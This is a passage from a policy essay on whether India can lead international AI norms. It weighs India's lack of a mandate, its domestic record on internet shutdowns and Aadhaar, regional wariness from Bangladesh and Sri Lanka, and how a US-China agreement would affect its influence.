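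The land-mine ban spread after the United States refused to join, but a group of states that leaves out the main AI developers could achieve less on frontier AI than the land-mine campaigners did. A country that clears and bans its own mines protects its people even if another country keeps using them, while a dangerous AI model can do harm far from the country that released it.

Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) say India's more immediate concern is managing wider adoption and its consequences, because the country is not yet advancing the frontier of AI. That is a reasonable basis for choosing which norms to promote. India could lead on norms for how hospitals, banks and welfare offices check AI systems before using them. It doesn't need a frontier developer to do this, and it will have evidence from a very large number of users.

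The institute will still need people who can do the testing. Finnemore and Sikkink treat expertise as an important source of influence for international organisations. In one of their examples, ecologists persuaded Mediterranean governments to create new agencies to clean up the sea and to staff them with like-minded ecologists. In another, World Bank economists resisted some anti-poverty norms because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. An institute's staff affect which problems it can measure, and therefore which norms it is likely to promote.

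India's own institute still has little money and no formal constitution, but its supporters can cite MOSIP as a reason for optimism, because it grew from a university team into a platform used in several countries. A university cell could have similar influence if it developed a health test in Hindi, Tamil and Bengali that other governments wanted to use. Such a test would not, however, help India judge whether a new model can attack a power grid.

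### India's claim to speak for others

Developing countries have not chosen India as their representative. Few African governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and Bangladesh's choice of Mojaloop shows that even a close neighbour may prefer technology from elsewhere.

Norm entrepreneurs rarely have a mandate. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker who was so affected by the battle of Solferino in 1859 that he helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. The organisation promoted the first Geneva Convention, which protected medical staff and wounded soldiers. Nobody had appointed Dunant to speak for the wounded, and he succeeded by persuading governments.

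India can do the same if it has a good proposal. It would then have to win support country by country, without assuming that other governments agree because their countries are poor or were once colonies. This role would be more modest than speaking for the Global South, but more credible.

Acharya's theory raises a further difficulty, because India is itself the powerful outsider in much of South Asia. Bangladesh is building its new payment system partly to depend less on proprietary foreign technology. India says it wants similar autonomy from the United States and China. Sri Lanka has a similar reason to be wary of an Indian grant that requires an Indian contractor.

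The Atlantic Council points out that Nepal, Sri Lanka and Bangladesh have no regional forum for comparing what they adopted from India, what they changed and what failed. India could support such a forum and let its neighbours set the agenda. Officials in Dhaka could explain why Binimoy attracted so few users, and India might learn more from that than from another memorandum.

### The democratic claim

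India's record at home weakens its claim to democratic legitimacy. Indian authorities have repeatedly shut down internet access, including during protests. India's data protection act also lets the central government exempt state bodies on grounds such as security and public order. Other countries could fairly ask why a government that can exempt its own agencies should help write norms on how AI uses personal data.

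Trikanad (2026), in *The Aadhaar Paradox*, makes a related criticism of Aadhaar, India's most famous digital export. The government introduced it as a voluntary identity for people without documents, then linked it to so many services that it became hard to avoid. According to Trikanad, about 0.01% of enrolled people had no earlier documents. Some people have lost access to welfare because the system failed to recognise their biometrics, and the central database creates a risk of surveillance. She argues that Aadhaar's Indian promoters present it abroad as neutral technology and leave out these disputes. These dangers are greater in countries with weaker courts.

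Tech Policy Press' *India's Digital Infrastructure Is Going Global* notes that similar digital tools have improved access to services in some places and reinforced exclusion and coercion in others, depending on local institutions. This partly defends India as a supplier, but it also means that an exporter should tell buyers which safeguards the system needs.

Defenders of India can reply that democracies have ways to correct their mistakes. The Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar but also recognised privacy as a fundamental right and limited the system's scope. Trikanad objects that the limits have been easy to get around in practice. Defenders can also argue that leaders on a norm seldom have spotless records. Some of the first campaigners for women's suffrage were American and British, though their own governments were slow to grant it. But those campaigners were trying to change their governments'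 conduct, while Indian diplomats are usually defending their government's.

How much this objection matters depends on the audience. Russia and Iran endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and neither is likely to reject an Indian proposal because of internet shutdowns. European governments and civil society groups might, especially if the proposal concerns surveillance. Pattanaik's plan for a law that binds the state would give India a better answer. If the police had to test a facial recognition system as thoroughly as a bank tests a lending model, Indian diplomats could recommend the same rule abroad without asking other governments to do more than India's does.

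### If the United States and China agree

The United States and China could settle the most important questions about frontier AI between themselves. Bradford discusses the political scientist Daniel Drezner's theory that other countries tend to converge on a standard when the great powers agree on it, but that when those powers disagree, rival standards emerge and each side looks for allies.

On this view, India has more influence while Washington and Beijing disagree, because each has a reason to want India's market and diplomatic support. An agreement between them would leave India with less to bargain over. Their 2026 talks on AI incidents did not produce such an agreement.

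Bradford thinks Drezner's theory is incomplete because a jurisdiction with a large market and strict, enforced rules can change company behaviour even while the great powers disagree. Companies find it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere. The EU has done this in several fields without American consent. India could do the same only if companies expected it to enforce its rules.

An American–Chinese agreement would also leave many decisions to other countries. The two governments might agree on how to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, but they have little reason to decide how an Indian lender should check for bias against women or which languages a hospital chatbot must handle safely. Indian regulators could still set those rules.
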